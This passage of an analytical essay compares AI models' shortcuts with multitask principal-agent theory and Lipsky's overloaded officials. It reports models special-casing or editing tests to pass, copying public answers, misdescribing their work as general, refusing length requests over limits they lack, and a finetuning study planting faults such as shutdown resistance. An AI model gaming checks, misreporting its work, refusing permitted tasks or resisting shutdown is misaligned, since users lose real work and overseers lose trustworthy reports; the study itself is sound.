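Economists have studied this problem in human workers for decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach what the tests covered. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students the answers, which closely resembles special-casing.

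In the model, an agent divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Effort has a personal cost to the agent, and more effort on one task usually makes effort on the other more costly. The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance. If the agent doesn't mind risk and does some of the unmeasured work anyway, the best α for the employer is

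α = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The displacement rate d is how much unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the two tasks are equally valuable and d is 0.5, the employer should pay only half of what measured performance is worth. Noise in the measurement lowers that payment further if the agent dislikes risk.

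Sometimes it is best not to offer an incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and every hour spent on one takes an hour from the other, the homeowner should pay a fixed price. In their model, people can enjoy working up to a point, so the contractor does a reasonable job without a bonus. Even for human workers, then, the theory can explain neglected tasks without assuming that people dislike all work.

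For a coding agent, the measured task is passing the tests, and the unmeasured task is everything else that makes the code useful. The equivalent of a fixed price would be to give the agent the same reward whatever it writes. GRPO would subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward and get zero every time, so the model would learn nothing from the task and keep its existing habits. A developer who can't tell general solutions from special cases might therefore do better to leave the task out of training, although the model would miss whatever it could have learned from it.

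Employers can also restrict what workers do instead of changing their pay, and Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such restrictions are most useful when performance is hard to measure. Making test files read-only, as in ImpossibleBench, is a restriction of this kind.

### What takes the place of effort cost

A model has no obvious counterpart to the burden that effort places on the teacher. An explicit length penalty comes closest, because it reduces the reward for every token the model writes, but the reward in the special-casing example includes no such penalty.

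Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the cost of effort with a limited supply of computation. Their agent has a fixed budget to divide among several aspects of quality, only some of which the developer evaluates. A token has no price in itself, but a token spent on one aspect is no longer available for another. The agent gives each aspect a weight:

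- evaluated aspect: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
- unevaluated aspect: (1 − λ) × w

The aspect's true value to the developer is w, and its weight in the evaluation is r. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens to divide between the tested and untested parts of a program. Both parts are worth 1 to the developer, the tested part has a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for the tested part and 0.5 for the untested part. If quality grows with the square root of the tokens spent, the agent maximizes its weighted total quality by spending 8,000 tokens on the tested part and 2,000 on the untested part. The developer would prefer 5,000 on each. With λ at 0.9, the untested part would get only about 100 tokens.

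The agent always uses all 10,000 tokens, so the model predicts that it will misdirect effort rather than save it. Microsoft's experiment with the table library fits this prediction, since access to the tests seemed to shift Claude's effort rather than reduce it.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation, not a bug that developers can correct. They prove that the agent underinvests in qualities that nobody evaluates, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that evaluation adds weight to all the others. The proof doesn't show how large the distortion is in real models, which depends on λ, and the paper contains no experiments. They accept that the distortion shrinks when evaluated and unevaluated qualities go together. For example, if the hidden tests are numerous and varied, a general solution may be the easiest way to pass them.

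They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. If each tool also needs its own check, five tools require 15 checks (5 for the tools and 10 for the pairs), and twenty tools require 210 (20 for the tools and 190 for the pairs). A developer who can run only three checks per tool would cover everything with five tools but only 60 of the 210 checks with twenty.

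One objection is that a single score for the finished work covers all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single number can push the agent in only one direction, so most aspects of quality remain uncontrolled. But the agent in their model also maximises a single number, the weighted sum of all the aspects. If two tools interact badly enough to spoil the result, a test of the result will lower the score even if nobody has checked that pair. The number of interactions is a bigger concern for faults that don't show in the result, such as a file deleted along the way.

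Difficulty could also have the same effect as a cost on effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that economists often represent an agent's limitations as costs for actions. If a model gets a general solution right only 40% of the time, attempting it has a high cost in this sense, because the model gives up a lot of reward on average. An observer could easily mistake such a model for one avoiding work.

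### An accidental reward for short correct answers

Some training code rewards brevity without anyone having asked for it. After GRPO has compared a response's reward with those of the rest of its group, it divides the result by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose a model answers a question four times, twice correctly and twice wrongly:

| Response | Value after comparison with the group | Push on each token |
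|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.0020 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0005 |

Per token, training encourages the short correct response four times as strongly as the long correct one, and discourages the short wrong response four times as strongly as the long wrong one. Over many rounds, correct responses should therefore get shorter and wrong ones longer.

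Liu and colleagues show that this division doesn't follow from the aim of raising the average reward, under which every token should get the full +1 or −1, however long the response is. They also found it in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although the formula for PPO, an older training procedure, doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where every chunk of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

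This bias could discourage checking. If a model finds the right answer after 1,000 tokens and uses another 500 to confirm it, the push on each token falls by a third. If the check turns a wrong answer into a right one, the push changes from negative to positive, so training still favours checking. The bias disappears on problems that the model always solves, because every response then has a value of zero. The Kimi length penalty still applies to those problems, where the model learns only from length.

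Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version they call Dr. GRPO. Responses kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO even after the reward had begun to level off, but grew less under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, this comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

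Other experiments also provide better evidence that training lengthens wrong answers than that it shortens correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 training steps with GRPO lengthened a model's wrong answers from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while its correct answers stayed at about 212. The test had only 100 problems, so the 14-token increase may be partly chance. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), the bias should shorten responses when a model is trained only on correct ones and lengthen them when it is trained only on wrong ones. In a partial test of this in *RL in Name Only* (2025), training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

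The bias could therefore cause models to skip confirmations, but it doesn't explain most of the documented cases well. It should have made failed attempts at the Tower of Hanoi longer, but the models' reasoning got shorter once the puzzles were too hard. It is also unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has trained its models with this division.

### Learning length from examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate examples of good responses. If few of the examples are long, the model may never learn to write at length.

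Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, tested this after finding that eight models, including the leading commercial ones of the time, rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words even when asked for 10,000 or more. No reply had reached its output cap. The researchers took 180,000 training conversations for GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, and removed those whose responses exceeded a given length:

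| Longest response kept | Share of the data kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most convincing because the longest output doubled in length even though the training sets differ by only 1.9% of the data, or about 3,400 conversations. The model had seen much longer texts in its first stage of training, so the limit on its output length apparently came from the example answers it was trained on later.

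Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words each, which they had GPT-4o plan and then write one paragraph at a time. After training on the enlarged set, the model could write more than 10,000 words in one reply. The 2,000-word limit no longer holds, but the experiment also suggests how such a limit could spread. Developers often train models on the outputs of other models, so a new model can inherit an older one's habit of stopping early.

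*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) repeats this explanation but takes the evidence from LongWriter. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) provide more recent support in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on tasks with 8 to 14 simple items, such as sorting ten support tickets into categories. When the system prompt stated that nobody would review the response, the example response completed only about 25–60% of the items. In the other examples, it completed every item. Some of the incomplete responses ended with a remark handing over the rest, some contained placeholders, and some just stopped.

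The trained model left lists unfinished in the setting where its examples did. It learned this without a length penalty or token limit, and the supposed lack of review didn't make the work any harder. The model was reproducing a pattern the researchers had written into its examples, but a user who saw only the unfinished lists might well think it slacked off when nobody was watching.

Imitation of training examples could explain the placeholders in GPT-4 Turbo's code, and why they became rarer when Aider changed the edit format. But OpenAI hasn't published those examples, so nobody outside the company can check how many contained placeholders. Short training examples also don't explain o3-mini's refusals in LIFEBench, because the model could produce roughly the requested length when the prompt was worded differently.

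### Raters who prefer longer answers

Developers also train chat models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chat model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This has tended to make responses longer. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites earlier research in which much of the gain in reward came from longer responses rather than better ones, and claims that current training methods "almost always" favour unnecessary length.

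On its own, this preference should therefore have made ChatGPT less likely to leave code out. A rater in a hurry might still accept a template with a confident closing remark, but the reason would be incomplete checking rather than a preference for short answers.

Correcting for raters' bias toward longer answers could reward shortcuts if the correction went too far. Suppose raters give a complete 700-word answer a score of 7 and a 200-word template a score of 4. Two points of the difference reflect the work missing from the template, and one reflects the bias. Subtracting 0.2 points per 100 words correctly removes only the point due to bias, leaving the complete answer two points ahead.

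But the developer sees only that scores rise by 0.6 points per 100 words. Deducting that full amount leaves both answers at 2.8, and any larger deduction gives the template the higher score. The developer can make the same mistake by working out the deduction on ordinary questions, where extra words are often padding, and then applying it to requests for code, where they are often the code itself.

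No public account of GPT-4 Turbo's training shows that this happened. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of a similar overshoot, though from a limit on reasoning length rather than a correction to ratings. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to be brief, with a cap of 4,000 tokens per response during training. Its average response on the 2024 AIME fell from 10,299 tokens to 2,622, and its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 65.3%. Its accuracy on the easier MATH-500 problems didn't fall. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the model did slightly better than the original on both tests. A developer who had tested only the easier problems would have had no reason to avoid the tighter cap.

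### One disposition or several habits

A model that skips checks, stops lists early and special-cases tests might have learned a general disposition to save effort, or each of these could be a separate habit with its own cause. If the disposition is general, training against it in one setting should help in the others, while separate habits would need separate remedies.

The best evidence that training teaches a general habit is that changes in response length spread across problems. Wu and colleagues looked at problems that a model already solved in every attempt before training. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so these problems initially gave it nothing to learn from. The model's responses to them still grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both hard and easy problems. The researchers argue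 that the model learned to use these words on hard problems, which then led to extra reasoning on easy ones.

Training a model to respond briefly to some problems also seems to shorten its responses to others. Wu and colleagues' method cuts only unusually long responses to problems that the model solves every time, which in their example was about 0.5% of responses. After this training, with a cap of 8,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 67% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME and solved 52.2% of the problems, up from 30.0%. The cap could also have shortened responses to hard problems, so the change may not come entirely from training on easy ones. Lewis-Lim and colleagues likewise found that length penalties on maths problems shortened reasoning about other subjects.

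Claude's effort setting changes how much the model reasons, reads and checks all at once, which is another sign that a general disposition to save effort is possible. But Anthropic designed the setting to do this, so it doesn't show that similar tendencies arise together by accident.

The documented cases look more like separate habits than a general wish to save effort, because such different remedies worked on them. A new edit format reduced GPT-4 Turbo's placeholders, a larger context window stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from rushing in Devin, and an instruction not to hard-code greatly reduced special-casing in Claude Sonnet 4. Several of the shortcuts, including much of the special-casing, also didn't clearly save work. Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up on the Tower of Hanoi because of length, which would be surprising if its rushing in Devin had come from a general reluctance to do long tasks.

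Separate habits therefore seem the better explanation for now, except that reasoning length clearly carries over from one kind of problem to another. But the comparison is weak because the cases involve different models, companies and years. A direct experiment would use copies of the same model.

Kane and colleagues made five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different hidden fault: unfinished lists, flattery of bad arguments, silence about risks, resistance to shutdown, or a preference for quick fixes. They trained each version on overt examples of all five faults, but let the training change only 5% of the parameters it would normally adjust. Four of the versions learned their own fault nearly as well as they would have with full training, and the other faults much less well. The version with the unfinished-list fault learned even its own fault poorly, perhaps because its examples were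 lists and the others were prose.

Those faults have little in common, so a lack of overlap between them doesn't count against a disposition to save effort. To test for one, researchers could train four copies of a model, each on one shortcut:

- leaving lists unfinished
- skipping the check of an answer
- special-casing tests
- wrapping up early when a countdown runs low

The researchers would train a fifth copy on fully completed versions of the same tasks, then measure all four shortcuts in all five copies on subjects not covered in training. If the shortcuts share a common disposition, the copy trained on unfinished lists should also skip more checks and special-case more tests than the fifth copy. If the habits are separate, each copy should get worse only at the shortcut it was trained on. With about 260 test tasks per copy, they would have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in skipped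 checks from 10% to 20%. They should also repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same data can produce different models.

If a model trained on one shortcut began taking others, it might still only have become careless in general. To test this, the researchers would need a sixth copy, trained on a fault that saves no work, such as padding answers with invented details. If that copy also began to skip checks and leave lists unfinished, carelessness would be the better explanation.

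They could also change how much effort each shortcut takes. For example, they could require a 300-word justification for every item the model leaves out of a list, so that skipping an item takes more writing than completing it. A model that was saving effort should then finish its lists, while one that was repeating a habit should keep leaving items out and writing the justifications.

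## Comparison with the routines of overloaded public officials

Public officials with more cases than they can handle also leave work out and treat what remains as the most anyone could reasonably do. Much of the research on them starts from Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have discretion, such as teachers, police officers, lower-court judges and welfare caseworkers. His theory is a useful comparison for language models because it explains shortcuts without assuming that anyone is lazy.

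### How routines become policy

Lipsky's analysis depends on five conditions of the work:

- Resources are chronically inadequate for the tasks.
- Demand for the service tends to grow to meet the supply.
- The agency's goals are vague, ambiguous or in conflict.
- Progress towards those goals is difficult or impossible to measure.
- Clients usually have no choice about using the service, which is partly why officials don't look mainly to them for approval.

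Public officials can be severely short of time. A legal aid lawyer might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively work for only a dozen. An observer found that one court dealt with 72% of its cases in a minute or less. Officials in this position often can't even consider whether gathering more information would be worth the time.

Hiring more staff may not end the shortage. Lipsky compares public services to the Long Island Expressway, where engineers added lanes to relieve rush-hour traffic, but the lanes attracted more drivers until the journey took as long as before. Mental health centres that expand their services can attract so many people that they have to cut back, and courts that add judges may become more tolerant of lawyers' delaying tactics.

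Overloaded officials develop coping routines, which are regular ways of simplifying their work. They ration service by making people wait or giving each person less time. They also process people by category. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it, so he arrests both men. Some officials put extra effort into a few cases, often promising ones, and do what they can with the rest. A public defender may take a handful of clients to trial and negotiate plea deals for the others.

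Officials also redefine their jobs to demand less. Lipsky argues that this closes the gap between what they are supposed to do and what they can do. A teacher who can't attend to every child may come to define the job as giving enough attention to a select group, and then think it unfair to be criticised for neglecting the others. Officials hold such definitions rigidly, because giving one up would bring back the strain it relieved. They come to believe that clients "receive the best that can be provided under prevailing circumstances". Lipsky objects that routines for coping with limited resources are not necessarily the best available.

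Lipsky's central claim is that officials' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A law may entitle every applicant to an individual assessment, but if the office gives everyone five minutes and a standard form, that is the policy applicants experience.

### What officials do under stress

Overload doesn't always make officials do less. Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015), in *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, reviewed studies published from 1981 to 2014 and sorted officials' responses to stress into three families. Officials move towards clients when they work overtime or bend a rule to help them. They move away when they ration their time, for example by saying that the office is busy and asking someone to return tomorrow. They move against clients when they become aggressive or enforce a rule rigidly. Tummers (2015), in *Street-level bureaucrats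 help clients, even in difficult circumstances*, gives the shares for four professions:

| Profession | Towards clients | Away from clients | Against clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Healthcare professionals | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Social workers | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Police officers | 37% | 22% | 41% |

Tummers concludes that most officials move towards clients, which contradicts the stereotype of the lazy bureaucrat. The figures support this for teachers and healthcare professionals. But more than 60% of the coping by social workers and police officers was away from clients or against them. The percentages are also based on the behaviour that researchers wrote about, so they may not match how often it happens day to day.

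There is good evidence that some officials respond to overload by working much harder. Tummers and a colleague interviewed workers who helped Americans sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. When the computer systems failed and requests piled up, one worker's team put in eighteen-hour days. Some quit, but many stayed.

Tummers (2015), in *The effect of coping on job performance*, studied the habit of favouring easy cases and found that frontline workers who gave priority to motivated clients performed better in their jobs. The link was weaker for experienced workers, who could also get results with difficult clients. The finding doesn't show that clients as a whole gained, because choosing clients who are likely to succeed can improve a worker's results even if the work is no better.

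### Gaming the English health targets

Officials can also work towards a measure of their performance instead of the measure's purpose. From 2001 to 2005, the English health service published yearly ratings of zero to three stars for each trust, an organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. Bevan and Hood describe this as "naming and shaming" in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they argue that such a regime rests on the assumptions that part of performance can stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming are unimportant.

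Wales was a natural comparison for England because it had broadly similar funding and goals but a different system of governance. According to LSE, where Gwyn Bevan is a professor, hospital waiting times had fallen in England by 2002 and risen in Wales. But Bevan's colleagues at the health inspectorate found signs that English hospitals and ambulance services had gamed the system to improve their ratings.

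One ambulance target required services to reach 95% of serious but not immediately life-threatening calls within 19 minutes. An invented example shows how a service could game it. Suppose it gets 1,000 such calls and reaches 930 in time, 20 short of the target. It could pass in any of these ways:

- Reach 20 more patients in time.
- Record 20 arrivals at nineteen and a half minutes as arrivals at nineteen.
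- Move 22 late calls into a less urgent category, which leaves 930 of 978, or 95.1%.

Only the first gets help to anyone sooner. The target also gives crews no reason to hurry once 19 minutes have passed, although the patient still needs them.

Bevan (2009) argues in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the targets brought real improvements in care, despite the gaming. A score can rise through gaming and real improvement at the same time. In Microsoft's experiment with the table library, for example, the demonstration page relied on more than half of the library parts that the researchers examined, while the others went unused or didn't work.

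### Discretion as a limited budget

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model the scarcity in Lipsky's theory mathematically. In each period, two households arrive and only one place is available. Under the official rule, the worse-off household gets it. When the other household would benefit more, a caseworker can override the rule, but only a limited number of times.

The caseworker has to compare the gain from an override now, Δ, with the value of saving it. Let V(τ, k) be the total welfare to expect with τ periods and k overrides left. The best policy is to override whenever

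Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is what the caseworker would lose later by having one override fewer.

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two periods, and a place gives a household 12 extra months of stable housing on average, with many small benefits and a few large ones (an exponential distribution). The rule already picks the right household half the time. Counting those cases as zero, an override saved for the second period gains 6 months on average. The caseworker should therefore override in the first period only if it would gain at least 6 months, which happens about 30% of the time. If every benefit were twice as large, the threshold would rise to 12 months, but the first-period override rate would stay at about 30%.

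Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. How often the caseworker should override depends on the shape of the distribution of benefits, and doesn't change if every benefit is multiplied by the same factor. In their two-period examples, the caseworker should use the override in the first period about 35% of the time if all households would benefit by nearly the same amount, but only 20% of the time in one where a few would benefit enormously, because waiting is worth more when such a household may still turn up.

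The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers used their own judgement rather than a written rule, so the researchers substituted a small decision tree trained on 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction.

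Caseworkers' overrides shifted with the number of free places. Caseworkers sometimes sent a household to a shelter when the tree would have put it in transitional housing. The odds of this were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. If it normally happened to 20% of such households, it would then happen to about 17%. When about six more households than usual had left the shelters, the odds were 16% higher. The odds that caseworkers departed from the tree's predictions were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays.

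These results show that caseworkers' decisions follow capacity, but are weak evidence for the budget model in particular. Pokharel and colleagues point out that any theory in which scarcity affects discretion would predict the link between decisions and free places, and that weekend staffing or a different mix of cases could explain the Monday results. Some of the overrides may also be errors by the decision tree.

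The monthly figures fit poorly with their description of overrides as concentrated early in the fiscal year, which begins in October. The odds of an override were 41% lower in December than in October, but only 29% lower in June. A caseworker using up a yearly allowance should have fewer overrides left in June than in December.

### Matching the routines to the model cases

Some of the officials' routines resemble the documented model cases much more closely than others. In the table below, a match is strong if the pressure and the work left undone are both similar and evidence connects them. It is partial if an important piece is missing, and merely verbal if the same word describes two different situations.

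| Model case | Officials' routine | Match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo gives a template instead of the code | Rationing | Partial |
| o3-mini refuses to write 8,192 words | Rationing | Verbal |
| Models check less after training with a length penalty | Routinization | Strong |
| Claude Code reads and checks less at a lower default effort | Routinization | Partial |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 wraps up early near a supposed limit | Accepting limits as fixed | Partial |
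| Models reason less about puzzles that are too hard | Favouring easy cases | Verbal |
| Agents write code for the tests alone | Target gaming | Strong |
| An agent calls a special case "reasonably general" | Lowering the idea of the job | Partial |

#### Partial answers and rationing

Giving a user a template instead of finished code is plausibly a form of rationing, since the user gets part of the service and has to do the rest. But nobody has shown that a shortage caused GPT-4 Turbo's templates. Aider reduced the omissions by asking for edits in a new format that used whole blocks of code. This suggests that a shortage wasn't the cause, since redesigning a form wouldn't lead an office short of time to give people longer interviews.

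The comparison with overloaded officials is even weaker for o3-mini, because a real shortage would have affected requests for "at least" 8,192 words as much as requests for exactly 8,192. A model that blames a limit it doesn't have is more like an official who makes the excuse that the office is too busy when it isn't.

#### Skipped checks and routinization

Length penalties create real scarcity, because every extra token lowers the score. The result also resembles mass processing, in which an official saves time by using one procedure for every client, though that procedure suits ordinary cases better than unusual ones. With the Kimi penalty, for example, Qwen3-8B used fewer tokens on both easier and harder maths problems, but the penalty reduced its accuracy far more on the hard ones.

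The model stays brief after training, when the penalty no longer applies. Officials' routines can also outlast a shortage, because officials come to see them as a necessary part of the job, but Lipsky expects the routines to change if the job does. A trained model, by contrast, would keep its habit until somebody retrained it or found an instruction that overrode it.

Claude Code's lower default effort looks more like a manager's decision to allow less time for each case. Users who saw a skipped check would blame the model, as applicants would blame the caseworker. This fits Lipsky's view that the cause lies in working conditions. The fit is only partial because, in the user's logs, most of the decline in file reading came before Anthropic lowered the default.

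#### Early endings and easy cases

Lipsky's officials treat the limits of their work as fixed when they could challenge them. Sonnet 4.5, running in Devin, similarly worked to a limit that it didn't question. But the officials really are short of resources, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had plenty of room left in its context window.

The budget model helps explain why a wrong estimate could have this result. When few overrides are left and much work remains, the best policy is to save them for exceptional cases. Similarly, an agent that really had very little room left would be right to skip some checks. Sonnet 4.5's policy may therefore have been reasonable and only its estimate wrong, though this doesn't explain why it spent so many tokens on summaries.

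The models wrote less about the Tower of Hanoi puzzles they couldn't solve, but this doesn't show that they favoured easy cases. An official who gives up on a hard case gains time for an easier one, whereas the models had one puzzle at a time and couldn't use the tokens they saved on another.

#### Test-only code and target gaming

Code written only to pass tests is the closest match to target gaming. In both, a score stands for a larger purpose, and someone can raise it without serving that purpose. An agent that edits a test to match its code is like an ambulance service that rewrites an arrival time, since both change the record. The trust risked losing stars in its rating, and a model in training loses reward when the tests fail. Economic models of workers with several tasks, such as Holmstrom and Milgrom's, apply to both cases without any assumption that the worker avoids effort.

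An important difference between the officials and the agents is how much they know about the measure. Ambulance managers knew the target and the penalty for missing it. The agents in the table-library experiment couldn't read the tests, but nearly all of them still succeeded in tailoring their work to the score. An agent evidently doesn't need to know a measure in detail to game it, as long as it can try again and see what changed.

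#### Lowering the idea of the job

The overloaded officials Lipsky describes narrow their job until they can do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did something similar when it called its special-cased function "reasonably general", describing the job in terms its code could meet. So did GPT-5.5 when it set out to implement only what the tests could detect.

But not all models cling to these narrower definitions as officials do. An instruction to write a general solution greatly reduced special-casing in Claude Sonnet 4 but not in Sonnet 3.7, so Sonnet 3.7 is more like the officials. It is also unclear whether such remarks guide a model's work or only describe it afterwards.

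### Where the comparison breaks down

Lipsky warns that his analysis may not apply where his five conditions are absent. If a legal aid office encouraged its lawyers to take only four or five cases at a time, he would expect them to behave differently. Language models meet some of the conditions much better than others.

Vague goals and poor measurement are as common in programming as in teaching. The other conditions fit language models less well. Scarce resources and growing demand mostly affect the company that runs the model. High demand once led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers, but one person's long request did not leave the model fewer tokens for the next person's. Users can also complain or leave, and Anthropic reversed a default setting after complaints. The condition that clients have no choice better fits a citizen whose benefits office uses a model.

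The most serious of these differences is that a chatbot has no queue of clients. An official rations time because an hour spent on one client is an hour less for another. When a chatbot writes five product descriptions instead of forty, the saved tokens don't go to another conversation. The operator, or whoever pays for the tokens, saves money.

This objection is weaker for agents, which often work through many items in one session. The budget model fits such agents better than it fits chatbots. In *Agent in a Bottle*, for example, all the items shared one budget, so a token spent on one was unavailable for the rest.

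A model also has no career. Officials can burn out, and Lipsky notes that idealistic ones often quit, which leaves agencies with the staff least bothered by the gap between the job and its ideals. Zacka (2018) spent eight months in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States studying how such work affects people morally. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so the requests it has already handled that day don't make it more cynical. Reinforcement learning favours some behaviours over others, somewhat as an agency keeps some workers and loses others, but the company training the model controls when this happens.

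Officials can also draw on their own time and money, which models don't have. They can skip lunch or stay late, and Tummers mentions a social worker who gave a client her own money for food. A model can't exceed a hard token limit. If it does more than the user asked, as when Claude Opus 5 checks its work unprompted, the customer or the operator pays for the extra tokens.

Finally, every copy of a model has the same habits. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 caseworkers skip an income check. An applicant has a 10% chance of getting one of them and may get a more careful caseworker on a second visit. If the agency instead uses one model that tends to skip the check in applications like hers, asking again is less likely to help, although a model's replies vary from run to run. Lipsky's claim that routines become policy may therefore apply more to models than to officials. A model can also be easier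 to correct, since a company can change one instruction for every user on the same day.

### Whether character matters

Lipsky attributes officials' routines to the structure of their work, not to tiredness or indifference, so language models' lack of fatigue and careers does not defeat the comparison. Chang and Brewer (2022) similarly read Lipsky as saying that discretion comes from coping with dilemmas rather than from officials' own values. Lipsky argues that differences in recruits' class backgrounds tend to disappear during training. He also cites the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who reviewed studies of doctors and concluded that their immediate working environment explains some important parts of their performance much better than their education does.

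Later research mostly supports him. *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025) reviewed 165 studies and found that most of officials' coping behaviour was associated with organisational and environmental factors, rather than the personal factors researchers often emphasise. These findings are correlational, but they are what we would expect if working conditions mattered more than character.

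Lipsky also separates what people do from what they could do. When a teacher gives up on teaching some children to read, this does not show whether she could teach them or whether they could learn. The same caution applies to an agent that special-cases a broken test but reports the fault when given an acceptable way to do so. In both cases, anyone who judged ability by the usual result would underestimate it.

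But this reply supports the comparison only for the pressure and the resulting conduct, not for the process that connects them. In Lipsky's theory, working conditions cause stress, and officials keep their routines partly because the routines make the job psychologically easier. Nothing in the model cases shows that a model has such stress to relieve. Training can explain the models' shortcuts instead, since it preserves whatever scored well under the conditions the developer set.

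Working conditions don't fully determine the response either. Under stress, the teachers in Tummers's figures mostly moved towards clients, while police officers most often moved against them. Models also respond differently to the same insistent user. OpenAI's GPT models exploited the public answers more than twice as often as Claude models did. The obvious explanation is that the models were trained differently, and the officials' professions may similarly explain their differences.

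### Street-level algorithms and novel cases

In 1980, Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Governments have since moved partway toward doing so. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 survey in which 26 American states had considered using predictive algorithms in child welfare and 11 were using them.

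In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) compared Lipsky's officials with algorithms that make decisions about people directly, for example by screening job applications or moderating posts. An official who meets an unforeseen case can think about what the rules are for and adjust the decision before acting. In their theory, the algorithms can't do this and can improve only after the decision, when someone trains them on new data.

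Suppose a benefits rule requires proof of address, and an applicant's home burned down last week. A caseworker can see that the rule wasn't written for this situation and accept a letter from the fire service. An algorithm that checks for a current utility bill would reject the application. If somebody added this case to its training data, it might handle similar cases properly later, but it would already have rejected this applicant.

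Officials should treat everyone equally under the rules but also respond to each person's situation. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls attention to this tension, which Lipsky named the "essential paradox" of their work. Algorithms promise consistency, but Green argues that they can't adapt to new or marginal circumstances as a person can.

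Many language models can now reason about a case before they answer, and sometimes this changes what they do. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a shortcut, reread an instruction that ruled it out, and returned to ordinary work. A model that can do this is more like Lipsky's official than like a 2019 screening program.

The theory is still useful because it suggests that a model that reasons less, whether at low effort or after a strong length penalty, may miss that a case is unusual. In the Claude Code transcripts, Claude invented a version number on a turn where it had done no reasoning. The large losses on hard maths problems after length training are also consistent with this, but a hard problem isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. A better test would check whether shorter reasoning hurts more on easy tasks with an unexpected exception, such as the applicant whose home burned down,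 than on equally easy tasks without one.

More reasoning doesn't guarantee a better decision. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the public answers even after rereading a reminder about them. An official may remember an odd case and handle the next one better, but a model usually starts from scratch unless its harness keeps notes or its developer retrains it.

When an algorithm fails, someone else often has to do the work it left undone. Saxena and Guha studied a child welfare agency for two years and found that caseworkers had to repair the disruption algorithms caused, without any extra time to do it. They also cite research on a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers reduced racial bias by overriding the tool's recommendations.

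Green is much less optimistic about such corrections. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what most of these policies expect of them. The Allegheny workers may have improved decisions on average and still missed many errors. An overloaded reviewer also has her own coping routines. If a model skips a check and she assumes it was done, nobody makes the check, even though the agency's records show two stages of review.

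### Predictions that would test the comparison

Training shapes everything a model does, so a broad training explanation can fit any result. A narrower version, which is easier to test, is that the shortcut is a fixed habit the model repeats whenever a request resembles those it was trained on. The comparison with officials adds the prediction that the shortcut depends on what else the saved effort could achieve.

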